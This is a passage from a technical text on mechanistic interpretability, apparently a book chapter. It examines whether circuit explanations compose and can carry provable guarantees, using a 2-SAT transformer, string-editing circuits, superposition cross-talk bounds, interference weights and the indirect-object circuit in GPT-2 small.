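In the Max-of-4 proofs, certified accuracy fell whenever the program summarised a part of the network separately. Researchers can also test directly whether explanations combine, by explaining each part of a network, putting the explained parts together, and measuring how often the result still behaves like the network. One team did this with parts that form a chain, and another with parts that overlap.

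*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) studies a chain of components. Its method comes from abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on simplified descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. For example, an analyser that tracks only signs can determine that a negative number times a positive one is negative, but it can't determine the sign of their sum. The abstraction function $\alpha$ turns a value into its description (−3 into "negative"), and the concretisation function $\gamma$ turns a description back into values. Classical abstract interpretation requires the description to cover every value the program could produce. Palumbo and colleagues keep both functions but only require the description to be right with high probability.

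### Four axioms

The analyst cuts the network into a chain of parts $t_1, \dots, t_n$. An interpretation is a readable program with the same number of steps, $h_1, \dots, h_n$, which work on symbols such as "the third clause is $x_1$ or not $x_2$". At each cut, the analyst supplies a function $\alpha_i$ that maps the network's activations to symbols and a function $\gamma_i$ that maps symbols to activations. Let $t_{\le i}$ be the first $i$ parts run in order, $t_{>i}$ the remaining parts, and $h_{\le i}$ the first $i$ steps of the program. The interpretation is valid at error rate $\varepsilon$ if, at every cut, each of the following conditions holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over inputs $x$ drawn from a stated distribution.

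1. Prefix equivalence: the program's first $i$ steps, run from the input, give the symbols that $\alpha_i$ reads from the network.
$$\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$$
2. Component equivalence: step $i$ alone gives those symbols when it starts from what the network really holds just before part $i$.
$$\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))$$
3. Prefix replaceability: the network's final output stays the same when the program's first $i$ steps replace the first $i$ parts.
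$$t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$$
4. Component replaceability: the final output stays the same when step $i$ replaces part $i$ alone.
$$t(x) = t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))$$

The equivalence axioms compare symbols inside the network, and the replaceability axioms compare final outputs. Neither pair implies the other. Replacement can change the output even when the symbols match, because later parts may also use information that the symbols leave out. Replacement can also leave the output unchanged when the symbols are wrong, if later parts are insensitive to the mistake. Replaceability also tests the third requirement, since $\gamma_i$ keeps only the named symbols.

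### The algorithm inside the 2-SAT model

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses of the form "this or that", such as $(x_0 \lor x_1) \land (x_1 \lor \neg x_2)$. It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Palumbo and colleagues generated two million random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable, and trained a two-block transformer on 60 per cent of them. The model takes a formula as a string and predicts "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" at the final colon. It was right on 99.76 per cent of the test formulas.

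The first block parses the formula. In each clause, the token for the second literal (a variable or its negation) attends mainly to itself and to the first literal, so the vector at that position describes the clause. The second block attends mostly to these ten positions, one per clause.

Its MLP layer then evaluates the formula. Only 34 of the layer's 512 neurons noticeably affect the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". The five variables have 32 possible assignments, and each of the 34 neurons responds to formulas satisfied by one or a few particular assignments. A strong activation in any one of these neurons is enough for the network to answer "satisfiable", so in effect it checks all 32 assignments at once.

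The researchers wrote two accounts of the neurons. The simple one lists the assignments that activate each neuron. Neuron 41, for example, activates if FFFFF or FTFFF satisfies the formula, where the letters give the truth values of $x_0$ to $x_4$. The other account uses small decision trees, which allow exceptions. Neuron 36 activates if TTFFF satisfies the formula and FTFTF does not.

The function $\alpha_1$ compares the vector at each clause with a standard vector for every possible clause and picks the most similar. In the reverse direction, $\gamma_1$ writes the standard vectors at the clause positions and an average activation at every other position. For the neurons, $\alpha_2$ treats an activation above 0.5 as "on", and $\gamma_2$ writes 2 for "on" and 0 for "off". The table gives the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence range for each error rate, with the decision trees first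 and the simple lists in brackets.

| Check | After the parser | After the 34 neurons | At the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% (30.9%) | 1.28% (0.29%) |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% (30.9%) | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.28% (0.29%) | 1.28% (0.29%) |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.28% (0.29%) | 0.43% |

The parser's symbols matched on every test formula, ignoring the order of the two literals in a clause. Replacing the parser still changes the final answer on up to 4.2 per cent of formulas, because $\gamma_1$ discards what the first block writes at the colon and any traces of earlier clauses. The ten clauses are therefore nearly all of the interface.

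The decision trees describe the neurons better, but the simple lists reproduce the final answer better because together they include all 32 assignments. A program that takes the "or" of the lists is therefore right on every formula and can disagree with the network only where the network is wrong. Its disagreement rate of 0.29 per cent is close to the network's own error rate. The decision trees leave gaps. For example, only TTFFF and FTFTF satisfy a formula that requires $x_1$ to be true, $x_2$ and $x_4$ to be false, and exactly one of $x_0$ and $x_3$ to be true. The rule for neuron 36 excludes formulas that FTFTF satisfies, the rule for neuron 150 excludes formulas that TTFFF satisfies, and no other rule covers either assignment. The program built from the trees therefore wrongly outputs "unsatisfiable".

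The value 2 in $\gamma_2$ matters for combining the parts. When the researchers used a lower activation for "on", in line with the 0.5 threshold, replacing the first two parts changed the answer on up to 24.9 per cent of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5 per cent with the simple lists. The real network adds up moderate activations from several neurons, while the program needs a single neuron to determine the answer. In contract terms, the neurons guarantee an activation above 0.5, but the last step assumes one of about 2. The same mismatch arose in the example where F could output 7 but H's contract covered values only up to 6.

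### What the error rates guarantee

Each error rate comes from running the checks on sampled formulas. For the parser, the researchers found no mismatch in about 80,000 test formulas. If the true mismatch rate were $p$, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{80000}$, which falls to 5 per cent at $p = 0.0000374$. So with 95 per cent confidence, the parser account fails on fewer than four in 100,000 formulas from the same random generator, though the test can't rule out rarer failures.

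This claim is about a distribution over up to $10^{20}$ formulas, since each of the twenty places can hold any of ten literals. A contract for single neurons covering every formula would be false, because for every neuron that is usually active when a certain assignment works, the researchers could find a formula that this assignment satisfies but on which the neuron does not activate enough.

Some of their analysis does cover every formula. From the weights alone, they bound how much of a second literal's attention goes to its own clause, and it is always more than half except in the first clause. They also prove that the colon's attention in the first block is nearly uniform, with every token receiving between 2.09 and 2.85 per cent. If every clause vector were exactly the standard one, each neuron's input would be an explicit function of the number of times each clause occurs. Together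 with the correctness of the simple program, this is a good part of a proof. The proof still needs a bound on how far real clause vectors stray from the standard ones, and on how that affects the 34 neurons. The Max-of-4 researchers had to supply bounds of this kind, and those were where they lost accuracy.

Errors add here instead of multiplying as they did in the earlier formula, which had a factor of $L^n$, because symbols either match or don't, and $\alpha$ rounds away small numerical errors. If each step fails on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the program's symbols are wrong on at most a share $i\varepsilon$ of them after $i$ steps. This extends the earlier sum for two parts that each work 99 per cent of the time. The condition on that sum also holds, because component equivalence tests each step on activations that the running network produces.

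The bound is still loose. For the 2-SAT model, it gives an error of about 18.6 per cent at the final answer, while the measured error is 1.28 per cent, because most mistakes about single neurons don't change the result of the "or" at the end. For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues can derive a similar bound only if every part of the network is invertible and $\gamma$ exactly undoes $\alpha$, conditions that few real networks meet.

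So they recommend measuring the prefixes directly. To show why, they replaced each clause in the parser's output with a random one 1 per cent of the time. With ten clauses, about 9.6 per cent of formulas then contain an error. The component checks on the later steps didn't change, but the prefix check at the final answer rose from 1.28 to 3.15 per cent.

Even the full set of checks can miss a fault if two neurons or heads carry the same information and the program describes both wrongly. Replacing one at a time changes nothing, because the other still works. Palumbo and colleagues sketch a stronger axiom that replaces any combination of nodes at once, but nobody can evaluate it efficiently in its present form.

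A more basic worry is that the result can depend on the choice of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The researchers also tested the known algorithm for addition modulo 113, which works with angles like the modular addition model in the previous section. It passed every check, with no mismatches on the test pairs, when $\alpha$ treated two internal values as equal if the difference had no effect later on. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the symbols failed to match on essentially every input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under assumptions it calls reasonable, arbitrarily powerful maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. A check is therefore less informative when its maps are more complex. In the 2-SAT model, $\alpha_1$ looks up the nearest standard vector and $\alpha_2$ applies a threshold, so neither could be solving the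 problem itself.

### Ten circuits in one string editor

Each part of the 2-SAT model has its own stretch of the network, but circuits found for different tasks usually share components. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested merging such circuits. Their model is a transformer with about 58 million parameters, trained on ten string operations. Six operations take one string and copy it, echo its last symbol, repeat it, reverse it, swap its first and last symbols, or move its first symbol to the end. The other four take two strings and join them in either order or delete one.

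To find a circuit for one operation, they froze the model and gave each activation in the attention and MLP outputs a number between 0 and 1. A 1 keeps the activation, and a 0 replaces it with its average over examples of that operation. They trained these numbers to keep the output close to the full model's with as few activations as possible, gradually forcing each number to 0 or 1. On four small transformers compiled from known programs, the method found exactly the right neurons.

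On the trained model, the circuits kept from 13 per cent of the activations (for copy) to 39 per cent (for prepend, which puts the second string before the first). Each circuit's faithfulness on its own task was between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means the same output distribution as the full model.

Overlap between circuits is a poor guide to what they can do. Most pairs share 20 to 30 per cent of their combined activations, and the circuits for reverse, swap and shift share 36 to 42 per cent. Two random sets of that size would share about 9 per cent. But the reverse circuit gets only 1 per cent of swap tasks right, and the shift circuit gets none right. The prepend circuit gets 88 per cent right on the task of deleting the second string, although it shares only 20 per cent with that task's own circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tried to find out whether overlap predicts faithfulness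 across tasks, but it lacked task pairs whose circuits worked on each other's tasks.

Faithfulness scores also need care, because they depend on which output positions are counted. The copy circuit scores 0.64 on swap over the whole output, because swapping leaves the middle of a string unchanged, but it scores 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers.

Mondorf and colleagues then took unions of two circuits, keeping an activation live if either circuit includes it and fixing every other activation at its average from the first circuit's task. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

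| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90 | 6 | 86 | 12 | 21 | 1 |
| Reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap | 65 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| Repeat with reverse | 80 | 78 | 69 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Swap with reverse | 57 | 2 | 0 | 45 | 60 | 33 |
| Swap with repeat | 89 | 13 | 0 | 56 | 84 | 31 |

The researchers emphasise the gains, such as 78 per cent on echo from the union of two circuits that could hardly do it separately, and take them as a sign of some modularity. That seems generous, because part of the gain may come from size alone. The full model does echo almost perfectly, and a union keeps more of that model than either circuit does.

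The losses matter more for proofs. The reverse circuit is right 96 per cent of the time, but adding the repeat circuit lowers its accuracy to 10 per cent. The swap and repeat circuits together can no longer repeat strings at all. If "this circuit reverses strings" were a contract, it would hold whatever else the engineer connected, as long as the inputs met its assumptions. But the claim here also assumes that every activation outside the circuit is frozen at its average, and adding another circuit unfreezes some of them.

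The circuit the method finds also depends on those frozen values. When the researchers used zeros instead of averages, the new and original circuits for the same operation shared only 19 to 54 per cent of their combined activations. The string-edit circuits meet none of the four requirements. Their boundaries consist of thousands of unnamed activations, the evidence is accuracy on 4,000 samples per operation, and influence from outside the circuits is large. Nobody fed one circuit's output into another, so error growth in a chain remains untested.

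### Larger models and checked merging

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found similar problems in language models with two to four billion parameters. They extracted circuits for six tasks using two search methods. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on the search method. The two methods' circuits for the same task also overlapped less (0.23) than one method's circuits for different tasks (0.56). Circuits made of single MLP neurons were specific to their tasks, but only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit consisted of neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples.

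A good faithfulness score also doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit search on an even mixture of two tasks that the model solves by different mechanisms. The resulting circuit was about as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit, though each task's own circuit transferred poorly to the other task.

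Merging circuits can work if every step is checked. *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) starts with 39 circuits from HuBERT, a speech model, each of which detects one English vowel or consonant. Plain unions failed because some circuits keep several times more weights than others and dominate the union, and because weights that one circuit needs can harm another. Wei, Dunbar and Penn therefore rescaled the circuits and merged them one weight matrix or set of connections at a time, keeping a merge only if every circuit's detection score stayed within 0.02 of the score it had on its own.

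They then built a syllable transcriber, in which one more circuit decides whether the vowel or the consonant comes first and the merged circuits fill in the two sounds. It transcribed 64.8 per cent of syllables correctly, against 66.0 per cent with separate circuits. The new skill comes from combining the detectors' labels in a template, which is an ordinary interface between whole classifiers. Inside the merged network, each merge requires rerunning every circuit in the group, so the work grows faster than the number of circuits. With contracts, adding a fortieth circuit would require checking only that circuit and its interface.

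## Many features in few dimensions: how circuits disturb one another

Wei, Dunbar and Penn found that the weights one speech circuit depends on can harm another circuit after a merge. Circuits also disturb one another in networks that have not been merged, because superposition makes the features they read overlap. The size of this disturbance determines whether a contract for one circuit can leave out the others. It is easiest to calculate in toy models, because their designers choose the features and so know what every direction represents.

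### What a small network learns when features are rare

*Toy Models of Superposition* introduced the standard experiment in 2022. The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a vector $h$ with only $m$ dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

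Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$ in which the network stores feature $i$. The network reads the feature back along the same direction and adds an offset $b_i$. Training minimises the squared error, giving more weight to errors on features that the designers declared more important.

A network with five features and two dimensions stores more features as they become sparser. When every feature is always present, it gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stores four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stores all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

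When five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap (dot product) of 0.31. The other pairs have an overlap of −0.81. If one feature is active with value 1, its neighbours have readings of 0.31, which an offset of −0.31 brings back to zero. The ReLU removes the negative readings. This correction can fail when several features are active. If both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, its reading is 0.62, and the offset removes only half of that. If a feature is active together with the two on the far side of the pentagon, its reading is 1 − 1.62 = −0.62, so the ReLU outputs zero and the feature appears to be absent.

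Training leaves these errors in place because they are rare. At 90 per cent sparsity, about 8 per cent of inputs have two or more active features, and at 99 per cent sparsity only one in a thousand do. The loss weights each case by its frequency, so inputs with at most one active feature dominate it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) adds that, in toy models, features that tend to occur together seem to overlap less than features that seldom do. This arrangement lowers the average loss but doesn't help prove a claim about every input.

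### Cross-talk when many features are active

Let $h = f_1 w_1 + \dots + f_n w_n$, where every direction has length 1. A circuit that needs feature $j$ takes the dot product of $h$ with $w_j$:

$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \ne j} f_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The sum on the right is the cross-talk. Suppose $k$ other features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, and no overlap is larger than $\mu$ in absolute value. The cross-talk is then at most $k\mu$, which it reaches only if every overlap has the maximum size and the same sign. Usually the signs are mixed and the terms partly cancel. If the terms are independent and have random signs, their variances add, so the sum of $k$ terms of typical size $\sigma$ has typical size $\sigma\sqrt{k}$.

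Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{d}$. (The squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each is $1/d$ on average.) The smallest version of GPT-2 has a residual stream of 768 dimensions, which gives an overlap of about 0.036. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and 50 other features are active, the cross-talk they add to a feature's reading is typically about 0.26, but it is 1.8 if all the overlaps are positive. A circuit would naturally count a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, which is above the typical cross-talk but far below 1.8.

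The same-sign figure still isn't the worst case, because it gives every overlap its typical size. An adversary who can choose which of 10,000 features with random directions are active, and who wants to disturb one particular reading, will choose the features whose overlaps with that reading happen to be largest.

| Active features | Typical cross-talk | Every overlap +0.036 | Worst choice among 10,000 |
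|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

So four or five well-chosen features are enough to make an absent feature look present. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this result for random directions. Cross-talk is of order $\sqrt{k/d}$ for a random set of active features, but an adversary who knows the directions can make it grow in proportion to $k$.

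Training might arrange the directions better than chance would, but no arrangement of 10,000 directions in 768 dimensions can bring the root-mean-square overlap below about 0.035. If every overlap had that magnitude, 50 features with positive overlaps would still produce a cross-talk of about 1.7.

### Why the circuit works and its contract fails

If the cross-talk is roughly normally distributed with a typical size of 0.26, it exceeds 0.5 on about 2.5 per cent of inputs. A circuit that depends on a few such readings is right most of the time, so its average faithfulness looks good. With ten active features instead of 50, the cross-talk exceeds 0.5 on only about six inputs in a million. Interference may be weaker still in real networks where training has separated the features that occur together.

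The contract "if feature $j$ is absent, its reading is below 0.5" must hold for every input without feature $j$, so a single combination of other features that raises the reading to 0.5 or above makes it false. This is the earlier problem of module H and its hidden input $w$, except that here the hidden input is the sum of all the other features. Ablation would not reveal the problem, because freezing the other features also freezes the cross-talk.

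Perhaps no real input produces the bad combination. The contract would then hold for the running network, but only because of facts about everything upstream of the circuit, and a proof would have to establish those facts.

There is some evidence that an adversary can exploit cross-talk. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) varied the sparsity in the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions to control how much the features overlapped. It reports that superposition controls how easily small, deliberate changes to the input mislead the network, and that making the network robust to such changes alters its superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive overlaps as the harmful kind, as in the pentagon example. This evidence is causal but limited to toy models, because nobody can measure superposition exactly in a network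 whose true features are unknown.

### Computing with overlapping features

Besides storing and reading features, a circuit has to compute new features from old ones. Two groups of theorists have worked out how a network can do this without giving each computation its own neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from a definition that resembles a contract. A set of yes-or-no features is $\varepsilon$-linearly represented if each feature has a read-off direction $r_j$ such that

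$$|r_j \cdot a(x) - f_j(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ in the set}$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation vector. They contrast this with the measure in the original toy models, which is an average error over inputs. They also show why it isn't enough for a flat boundary to separate the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The gap between the two may be arbitrarily small, and then the next layer may be unable to compute even "A and B" from the two features.

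Their main example is a layer that computes the AND of every pair among $m$ features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, each computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$, so 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. In their construction, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds whenever at least two features in its subset are active. To read "A and B", the next layer averages the neurons whose subsets contain both.

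Suppose 20 neurons contain both A and B, and one of these also contains C. If A and C are active but B is not, that one neuron wrongly outputs 1, and the average is 0.05 instead of 0. If ten such features are active along with A, each in a different one of the 20 neurons, the average is 0.5 and the reading is useless. The construction therefore limits how many features may be active at once.

In such a layer, several neurons together compute "A and B", and each of them also helps compute other ANDs. Replacing 20 neurons with an exact program for "A and B" would change every other AND that uses those neurons. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) calls the general case, in which subnetworks share parameters, circuit superposition, and says circuits in real models are highly unlikely to avoid it.

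The theory also implies that being able to read a named variable from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that all the pairwise ANDs can be read with small error from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights.

Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that this sharing is hard to avoid. A layer can store a number of features exponential in its number of neurons $n$, but for a broad class of tasks it can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ new ones. This limit holds for any activation function, even when some errors are allowed. Since the number of features a layer can compute is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, a network that computes as many as it can has no spare weights to keep circuits apart.

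They also build a network that computes pairwise ANDs exactly. Each feature gets a random code, a small set of neurons that it switches on, and averaging over those neurons recovers the feature. Codes overlap so little that a threshold of one half removes the cross-talk completely. To compute "A and B", the network adds both features on the same set of neurons and subtracts 1. The method needs about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons for $m'$ outputs if at most two inputs are active. For $v$ active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about $v2^v\log m$, where $m$ is the number of input features. The part $v2^v$ is 8 for two active features, about 10,000 for ten and more than $10^{16}$ for 50.

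It is unsettled whether trained networks compute this way. Adler and Shavit point to later work that found their shared-code technique in small trained networks. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the all-pairs task, unlike the sparse theoretical constructions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes one proposed example, as its title indicates.

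### Cleaning up between layers

Small errors can grow along a chain of layers, as they did in the Max-of-4 bounds. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by inserting an error-correction layer after each computing layer. The simplest version of the idea, for a single feature, is the function

$$g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2z - 1.5)$$

which turns every reading below 0.25 into exactly 0 and every reading above 0.75 into exactly 1. An error smaller than 0.25 disappears. An error between 0.25 and 0.5 shrinks, while one between 0.5 and 1 grows by up to a third. In a real layer the clean values go back into overlapping directions, which creates new cross-talk, so the layer in the theorem only reduces the error by a large factor.

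A network of width $d$ that alternates the two kinds of layer can imitate a logical circuit with many steps and up to about $d^{1.5}$ gates per step, ignoring logarithmic factors. This would meet the fourth requirement, since the error no longer depends on the length of the chain. But the theorem requires the number of active features to stay below the limit at every step, and it holds only for "all but a negligible fraction" of the inputs that meet this condition.

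Adler and Shavit remove the error altogether, so they can chain their layers. There is little evidence that trained models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite plateaus in the smallest GPT-2, where small changes to an activation hardly change the output, but they call this evidence weak.

Error estimates for several layers are easy to get wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) extends the theory from single ANDs to whole small networks packed into a larger one. It also corrects an earlier sketch by Bushnaq and Mendel, in which the errors grew out of control after several layers. In the corrected version, the main source of error is signal leaking from active circuits into circuits that should be inactive, and each circuit can use only a small fraction of the neurons. A follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, relies on no two circuits sharing more than one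 neuron. A designer can enforce this rule, but there is no reason to expect trained networks to follow it.

### Interference weights

Overlapping features also distort the connections between circuits. Virtual weights measure how much a later layer picks up from an earlier one, and they can also connect single features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reinterpret the 2022 toy model as a circuit that should connect each feature only to itself. The virtual weights are then the entries of $W^TW$, and those between different features are accidents of the compression, which they call interference weights.

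Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random seeds. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a second toy model, with a more complicated circuit to learn, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights could not remove the interference. In a note they describe as preliminary and low in confidence, Olah and colleagues suggest that interference weights may be "the fundamental bottleneck" for describing a model's circuits globally rather than on one example at a time.

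Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the layer using more interpretable features, and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. One of these weights connects the token "IN" to the output "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Yet it is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output.

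Turner, Wu and Batson then removed the weights that had the least effect on the model's outputs. Removing 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. But keeping 90 per cent of the total benefit from helpful weights would still take an estimated 2.4 per cent of all virtual weights, or about eight million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that identifying interference weights is necessary but not sufficient for reading circuits globally.

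Even if interference weights could be identified perfectly, a proof about the original network would have to account for them, because they act whenever the network runs. Olah and colleagues suggest, with reservations, that alignment research may be able to ignore these weights because the model gains nothing from them. The figure of 0.01 nats is an average over sampled text, but a guarantee would have to bound the combined effect of about 230 million discarded weights on the worst input. It would also have to bound the transcoder's error.

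### Three replies, and what each costs a proof

A contract can assume a limit on the number of active features. With 10,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the highest limit that protects a typical reading is three. Allowing 50 active features requires about 84,000 dimensions by the same calculation. Li and colleagues prove the general pattern for pairwise ANDs when the total number of features, $m$, is much larger than the number of active features, $k$. Getting correct answers for every choice of $k$ active features requires a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2\log m$, compared with $k\log m$ for a random choice.

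The previous part must also guarantee the limit for every input in the set. That guarantee is hard to carry from one part to the next. If 50 features are active and the next layer computes all their pairwise ANDs, 1,225 outputs are active. With overlaps of 0.036, even the typical cross-talk is then about 1.3.

The assumption is much easier to prove at the input of a language model, where exactly one token occupies each position. The Max-of-4 model stores 64 tokens in 32 dimensions, so its tokens overlap too, but with one token per position, the effect of every overlap fits in a 64-by-64 table. Deeper in a network, no such rule is guaranteed, and someone would first have to identify the features, for instance with a learned dictionary.

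Instead of limiting the active features, the contract can include cross-talk as an error term. It then guarantees a reading within $E_j$ of $f_j$, where

$$E_j = \max_{f} \left| \sum_{i \ne j} f_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j) \right|$$

and the maximum runs over every combination of features that the assumption allows. This is pessimal ablation applied to features, and it is sound. The next part must work with any reading inside that range, though, and in the example with 50 active features the range is about ten times wider than the threshold. A proof can narrow it by showing that certain features never occur together, or by keeping the individual $f_i$ as variables. Each exclusion needs its own proof, and each extra variable makes the boundary larger, until the circuit's interface is most of the residual stream.

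A probabilistic bound is much cheaper in dimensions. For random directions and a random set of active features, Li and colleagues derive the number of dimensions at which a simple threshold reads all $m$ features correctly with high probability:

$$d \approx k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln(m-k)}\right)^2$$

With 50 active features among 10,000, the formula gives about 2,500 dimensions, though it is exact only in the limit of very many features. That is a thirtieth of the worst-case figure but still more than three times the size of the GPT-2 stream in the example. A circuit that needs only a few of the readings can work with fewer dimensions.

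The bound depends on an assumption about which features are active. Features in real text are correlated, and learned directions aren't random, so the engineer would have to estimate the distribution from samples. Many computations share the same readings, so one unusually large reading spoils all of them, and sampling can miss these joint failures. In one simulation by Li and colleagues, with 1,024 active features and an unrealistically large total number of features, the network made no mistakes in 4,096 random draws. They separately calculated the expected number of errors per draw as about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$, almost all of it from draws too rare to appear in the sample.

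## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small: average agreement and backup heads

Researchers also rely on samples when they test circuits in trained language models. The circuit they have studied most is in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how this model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model has to choose the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". They call this task indirect object identification (IOI).

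The prompts came from 15 sentence templates, filled in with random names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, and the gap averaged 3.56. This comparison ignores every other word. The model's average probability for the right name was only 49 per cent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy on the task at roughly 80 per cent, presumably because it counts an error whenever any other word ranks first.

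### Path patching, from the output backwards

A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one left. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find which of the model's 144 attention heads do this. Path patching measures how much one head affects a chosen later part of the model, called the receiver, through paths that don't pass through other heads.

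1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on the same prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Store the activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI prompt again. Set the head under study to its output from the three-name prompt, and freeze every other head at its output from the IOI prompt. Record what the receiver would now read.
3. Run the IOI prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and compute everything after it normally. Note how much the average logit difference changes.

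They began with the logits as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference most. These heads attend to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59. Their OV circuits also copy names in general, putting the input name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers then made these heads the receivers, found which earlier heads influence them, and continued back towards the input.

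| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the subject to the token after its first mention |
| Induction | 4 | At the second mention, attend to the token after the first mention |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second mention, attend to the first mention |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, attend to the second mention and steer the name movers away from the subject |
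| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one about which name is the subject and one about where its first mention stands. To separate them, the researchers built prompts in which one or both signals were wrong and copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those prompts into the original run. The average logit difference was roughly

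$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The formula gives 3.30 for the intact model, which really has 3.55, and −3.30 when both signals are wrong, where the measured value was −3.16.

These signals are the closest thing in the circuit to named variables. A contract for the name movers might assume that both signals identify the subject and guarantee that the other name gets the higher logit. But the researchers could only move the signals between prompts and did not fully work out how the heads encode them. The formula also describes averages.

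### What the faithfulness score averages

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over three-name prompts from the same template. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference after this replacement and $F(M)$ the full model's average logit difference, 3.56. The two differ by 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

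This test knocks out only the attention heads outside the circuit and leaves the MLP layers running. Knocking out any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore depends on twelve MLP layers whose role nobody has explained, and a proof would have to include them.

A circuit with a high faithfulness score can still leave out redundant parts, for example when a model contains two separate circuits and answers correctly if either one works. To detect such omissions, the researchers defined completeness. Remove the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and the results should stay close for every $K$:

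$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small}$$

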